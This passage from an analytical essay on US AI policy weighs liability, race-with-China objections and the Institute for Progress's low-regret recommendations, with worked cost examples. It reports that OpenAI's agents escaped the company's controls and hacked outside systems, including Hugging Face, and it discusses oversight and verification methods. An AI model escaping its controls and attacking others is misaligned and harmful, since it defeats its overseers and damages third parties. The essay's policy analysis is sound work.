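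But outsiders bore part of the harm from this accident. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair systems that it had not put at risk, and someone else's application on Modal became a base for further attacks. Suppose the developer would lose 10 points in an accident and outsiders would lose 30, and that a safeguard would use up 2 of the developer's points but make the accident 10 percentage points less likely. The safeguard would save the developer only 1 point on average, so a developer that considers only its own interests won't adopt it. It would save the country as a whole 4 points on average, twice what the developer gives up.

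This is the kind of market failure the IPCC required before calling a climate policy no-regrets. A law that made developers compensate their victims could correct it without specifying which safeguards to use. In the example, the developer would then save the full 4 points and choose the safeguard on its own.

Compensation has limits, though. No company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters. It is also unclear how the law would treat an attack that no human ordered. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability.

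OpenAI's own losses complicate this reply. The company suffered heavy losses from the attack, and it already had the monitoring software but hadn't used it where it was needed. Some of the neglect was therefore an ordinary mistake, and a regulator would do better only if its inspectors were likely to notice what the company's staff had missed.

### When a lost race looks worse than an accident

Supporters of speed can reply that accidents are worth accepting. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and that "therefore speed wins". Even Amodei, who now wants the industry to slow down together, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries who do not share American values, according to Abiri.

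Some people who worry about AI safety hold a more careful version of this view. In late 2026, American security agencies and several large technology companies called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking and hacking. thezvi expects AI to gain other abilities that nobody foresees, and thinks some could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. On this view, a lead is itself a safety measure because it gives defenders time.

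One reply is that no lead lasts long. The Asia Society notes that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. But this evidence is about commercial products, and a military advantage might last longer.

An accident can also make the country lose its lead. OpenAI's two main training stops in 2026 lasted 25 days in total. If a safeguard delays a developer by three days but lowers the chance of a 25-day stop by more than 12 percentage points (3 ÷ 25), it saves time on average, so even someone who cared only about speed should accept it. If the accident would stop work for 60 days, the safeguard would need to lower the chance by more than 5 points.

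Safeguards that cause longer delays are harder to justify in this way. Extensive monitoring might delay a developer by about two weeks, according to the earlier estimate. To save time overall, it would have to lower the chance of a 25-day stop by 56 percentage points, or of a 60-day stop by 23. Anyone who supports it also has to count the other harm an accident would cause.

If the American lead over China is short, a stop and a safety delay each use up a larger share of it. The Asia Society puts the lead at only two to three months, well below most broad measurements. On that estimate, a 25-day stop would use up roughly a third of the lead and a three-month safety delay could use up all of it, so the objection remains strong against long delays.

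### Accidents that America cannot prevent

American caution also does not make Chinese systems safe. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system or helped someone start a pandemic, Americans could die no matter how careful their own companies had been.

This objection is weak for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Preventing an intrusion by an American system protects the American victim completely, even if Chinese AI agents attack somebody else. The objection matters for catastrophes that would hurt everyone, whichever country caused them.

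Suppose each country has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe, independently of the other. The chance that at least one occurs is 19%. If American precautions cut the American risk to 5%, the total falls to 14.5%. That drop of 4.5 percentage points is 90% of the 5-point drop the precautions would produce if China posed no risk. If the Chinese risk were 50%, the same precautions would lower the total only from 55% to 52.5%, which is half of the 5-point drop.

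More seriously, American caution could make a Chinese catastrophe more likely, for example by letting a careless Chinese developer take the lead. In the example where both risks start at 10%, the American precautions would still lower the total risk unless they raised the Chinese risk above about 14.7%. A short test is very unlikely to raise it that much, but a pause long enough to change which country leads might.

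Some measures also protect Americans from foreign systems. Brundage and Werner suggest that the government pay to repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Repaired software resists attacks by both Chinese and American agents, so its value does not depend on which country has the accident.

### Weighing one measure against another

None of the four objections refutes the basic claim that preventing an American accident has value whether China is racing, following or cautious. But that value does not justify every measure, as another invented example shows.

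Suppose an accident would do 60 points of harm whatever China does. The forced stop that followed would add 20 points if China is racing and 5 if it is a fast follower. The government can require monitoring, which makes an accident 10 percentage points less likely, or a long hold before release, which makes it 15 percentage points less likely. Monitoring itself does 2 points of harm if China is racing and 1 otherwise. The hold does 15 points of harm if China is racing, 5 if it is a fast follower and 3 if it is cautious.

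| Net value compared with doing nothing | China racing | China a fast follower | China cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | +6 | +5.5 | +5 |
| Long hold | −3 | +4.75 | +6 |

Both measures prevent harm in all three cases, and the hold prevents more. But the country would regret the hold if China were racing, because the delay would do more harm than the accidents it prevented. Monitoring is better than doing nothing in every case, but it is not quite no-regret on the best-use standard, because the hold would be worth one point more if China were cautious.

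## Measures that experts propose as low-regret, tested against their own criteria

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published in August 2026, the Institute for Progress proposes 23 measures that it thinks the United States is unlikely to regret. They cover seven areas: transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification technology, resilience, the American lead over China, and diplomacy. The list followed an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

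In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same report, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They call their measures low-regret, not no-regret, so they claim only that the worst-case loss is small. The evidence for the danger they want to prepare for is mixed. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's index showed no acceleration by August 2026.

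### Five criteria, and a two-part proposal for pacing

According to IFP, a measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries;
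5. avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The third criterion resembles the climate-policy idea of a measure worth doing anyway. A measure can pass by being either cheap or useful for something else, so even a very expensive one can qualify. For example, a new power line costs a great deal, but the country would use the electricity even if AI research never became dangerous.

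The fourth criterion rules out promises that bind only careful developers. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause would have failed it, since a careless rival could have kept training. Between countries, it directly addresses the race objection, because a measure that strictly meets it should barely slow American developers.

The 23 measures prepare for pacing but do not begin it. For pacing itself, IFP proposes that the government and companies first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and researchers from that research to spreading existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP thinks this could still allow much faster progress than today's.

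The table tests four of the recommendations. The regrets are rough calculations that use the earlier conversion from computing power to months.

| Measure | Money and staff | Computing power and time | When the United States would regret it | Size of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Staff time at CAISI and the companies | None until someone enforces a threshold | A false alarm while China is racing | About six weeks, if developers move a quarter of their computing power |
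| Disclosure of risk management | Perhaps a few hundred hours per company each year | Almost none | Published details help a racing China | Close to zero for the legal duties; about two weeks if voluntary disclosures made Chinese chips 10% more productive |
| Verification consortium | Tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster, plus prizes and pilot projects | A few chips and scarce specialists | China refuses an agreement, or signs one and cheats | Wasted money if it refuses; possibly months of lead if it cheats |
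| Longer American lead | Lost chip sales and friction with allies | None lost; American developers may gain chips | China was not racing, and the controls provoke it | Unknown, and possibly the largest of the four |

### Risk thresholds

IFP wants CAISI to write the thresholds with advice from American and foreign AI companies, chipmakers and independent testers. As illustrations only, IFP suggests an AI system that discovers an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption, or one that designs an effective biological weapon that someone could make for less than a set amount with equipment on the market. IFP says present levels of automation do not justify enforcing anything.

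Writing guidelines takes staff time but doesn't stop anyone's research. CAISI would need more people, and IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year, which would also pay for many other duties.

Enforcement could take up much more of the lead. If developers responded to a false alarm by moving a quarter of their computing power out of research, they would lose about six weeks, more than a fifth of a six-month lead. A threshold also makes such a mistake more likely. If it raised the chance by five percentage points, it would add about two days of expected delay.

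However, IFP fears that without a plan, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as the proposed ban on new AI data centres. A threshold that made such a ban less likely could save time on average, but nobody has measured either effect.

IFP also acknowledges that rules enforced only in the United States might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Writing a threshold does not breach the fourth criterion, but enforcing it unilaterally could. The recommendation is low-regret largely because it postpones the decision about enforcement, which carries the competitive risk.

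### Disclosure

IFP proposes legally requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including one involving a model used internally.

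Existing laws leave a large gap in disclosure. By IFP's reading, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped its controls and hacked other companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

These duties would use almost no chips and need not delay a model. They might take roughly as much work as the 2024 federal reporting proposal, which came to about 333 hours per company each year. The United States would therefore have little to regret from adopting them, even in a close race.

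The voluntary disclosures are riskier. IFP wants companies to share how much each stage of training contributes to progress, and how best to divide computing power among the stages. This would help a rival short of chips. IFP replies that the leading companies in both countries probably know most of this already, and its proposal would let American companies keep recent breakthroughs secret. If IFP is wrong, and the information made Chinese chips 10% more productive, Chinese developers would gain about two weeks.

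### Verification technology

Neither country is likely to accept limits on AI research unless it can check that the other is obeying them. IFP therefore proposes a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to develop ways of checking. Power meters might show whether a data centre is training a model or running it for customers. A trusted AI inspector could examine secret data, report only whether the data's owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its own memory.

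Another method is to re-run a small random sample of a data centre's work and see whether the results match. If inspectors re-run a fraction f of the jobs and a cheat needs k forbidden jobs, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Re-running 1% of jobs gives a 95% chance of catching a cheat that takes 300 jobs, but only about a 40% chance if it takes 50. The method cannot catch work in data centres the inspectors don't know about, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones.

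The research is cheap by industry standards. A test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and $50 million would be 0.2% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. Researchers are scarcer than money, with barely 50 in the field worldwide by some optimistic counts. If China never signs an agreement, most of the investment is wasted, though American companies could still use the technology to check one another.

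A bad agreement would be much worse than none, because the United States could lose months of its lead if it slowed down while China cheated undetected. IFP concedes that its proposed contests between teams would not match the efforts of a determined state, and that a developer might disguise training as ordinary use.

Partly developed verification could be worse than none if governments behave like the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 468*. In the model, two firms race under the threat of a disaster that would ruin both. Each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and better monitoring reduces the disadvantage of waiting for that confirmation. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only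 much faster detection restores it.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless welcomes IFP's list. He compares AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake, and thinks having more options would help in a crisis.

### Extending the American lead

In August IFP put the American lead at about eight months and the advantage in computing power at tenfold. It thinks policy could, at best, stretch the lead to more than two years. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the computing advantage above a hundredfold and add "several months" to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs could add about seven more months, by an industry estimate.

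Eight months plus seven is 15, so computing power would have to add at least nine months to reach two years. By the earlier conversion, going from tenfold to a hundredfold would add about 11 months. The best case is therefore possible, but only if nearly everything works. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies was more sceptical in Fortune (2025), calling a lead of more than a year or two unrealistic even under extremely aggressive controls. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress claimed that the government could double the lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already had.

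The early effects of tighter controls are mixed. Ahmed reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, while DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and losses to American firms among the persistent problems. The policy also may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts something in between.

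The controls are most valuable if China is racing. If China is cautious, they may fail the fourth criterion, because they hold back a careful country as much as a reckless one, and they might also persuade China to start racing. The other three measures are mostly regrettable if China is already racing, because the United States would be giving up speed or information to a rival. Adopting all four together therefore spreads the risk somewhat, since a false alarm that wastes six weeks does less harm when the United States leads by 15 months. But harsher controls could also make China less willing to join the agreement that the verification technology is meant to support.

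A reader of Fist and Khan's essay raised the more basic objection that extending the lead seems to require more research into ever more capable models, when the other measures are supposed to move resources away from that research.

That objection is only partly right, because the United States can also extend its lead by slowing China down, which is mainly what chip controls and protection against copying do. The objection is much stronger against the recommendations to build power stations and data centres faster, because companies could use the new capacity to automate AI research. IFP's conditions for faster permits cover matters such as electricity and payments to local communities, not safety research. Even the chip controls could speed up American research a little, since IFP says every chip sold to China is one fewer for American organisations.

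IFP answers that a longer lead would make caution easier to justify, so companies could use more of their chips for safety work. Armstrong's race model supports this, but only for a leader that wants to be cautious. Nothing on the list requires a company to use the extra time that way. A longer lead over China also would not end the competition between American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

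Better protection of models against theft largely avoids the tension, because it preserves the lead without making research faster. RAND estimates that a small secure data centre would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. Some of IFP's resilience measures also do well. An early-warning system for new diseases, at $80 million a year, would be valuable even if AI never helped anyone make a virus, and it would take no time from AI developers.

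### "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of AI because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". The two countries would also exchange some safety methods and tell each other about their precautions. He thinks enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, so the benefits of verification technology are further off. He also opposes any deal in which China offers more safety in return for looser chip controls.

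Sharing safety methods can help a rival build more capable models. Sheehan judges a method by weighing how much it improves safety against how much it improves capability. He thinks that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

To check this with the earlier examples, suppose each country has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would hurt both, and the technique cuts China's chance by a quarter. The total risk falls from 19% to 16.75%. If 2% more capability is equivalent to 2% more computing power, China gains about three days. With a 30% chance that China is racing, sharing the technique is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than about 17% as bad as losing the lead. If China is certainly racing, that threshold rises to about 56%.

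The calculation assumes that China uses the technique to reduce its risk rather than to take bigger gambles. In the race model by Stafford and colleagues, cutting a system's risk from 21% to 16%, about what a technique that made it 25% safer would do, raised the overall danger. Sharing is safer when the rival would deploy the system anyway. Sheehan also warns that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it.

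### What expert surveys and lists can show

Surveys don't yet supply the missing estimates of cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The 272 participants considered how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They did not rate how well any remedy would work, so the study cannot show whether a measure is worth its cost. They also disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record.

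*Expert Survey* (2025) comes closer, because it asked specialists to rate research areas by importance and tractability. An area counted as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that killed more than 100 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. But important, tractable research can still take scarce people away from something better. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies possible remedies without evaluating their cost, effectiveness or interactions. Interactions matter for IFP's list, where chip controls could make diplomacy harder.

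Because IFP published its criteria, readers can check whether each measure meets them. But IFP doesn't estimate how much of the lead its safety measures would use up, and it chose both the criteria and the measures that passed.

Their institution's aims probably influenced both choices. The Institute for Progress says it works to accelerate and shape scientific, technological and industrial progress, and it was already campaigning for faster permits before it recommended them here. An institute with that aim is unlikely to list measures that mainly slow progress. For the same reason, its support for disclosure and risk thresholds is more persuasive than the same advice from a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its funding suggests no obvious bias on this question. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended $9.3 million in general support over three years through its innovation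 policy programme.

There are also fewer independent expert opinions than expert reports. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for transparency that IFP builds on. Saif Khan, one of the two lead authors of IFP's list, also co-wrote the CSET report, so the agreement between them partly reflects one person's views.
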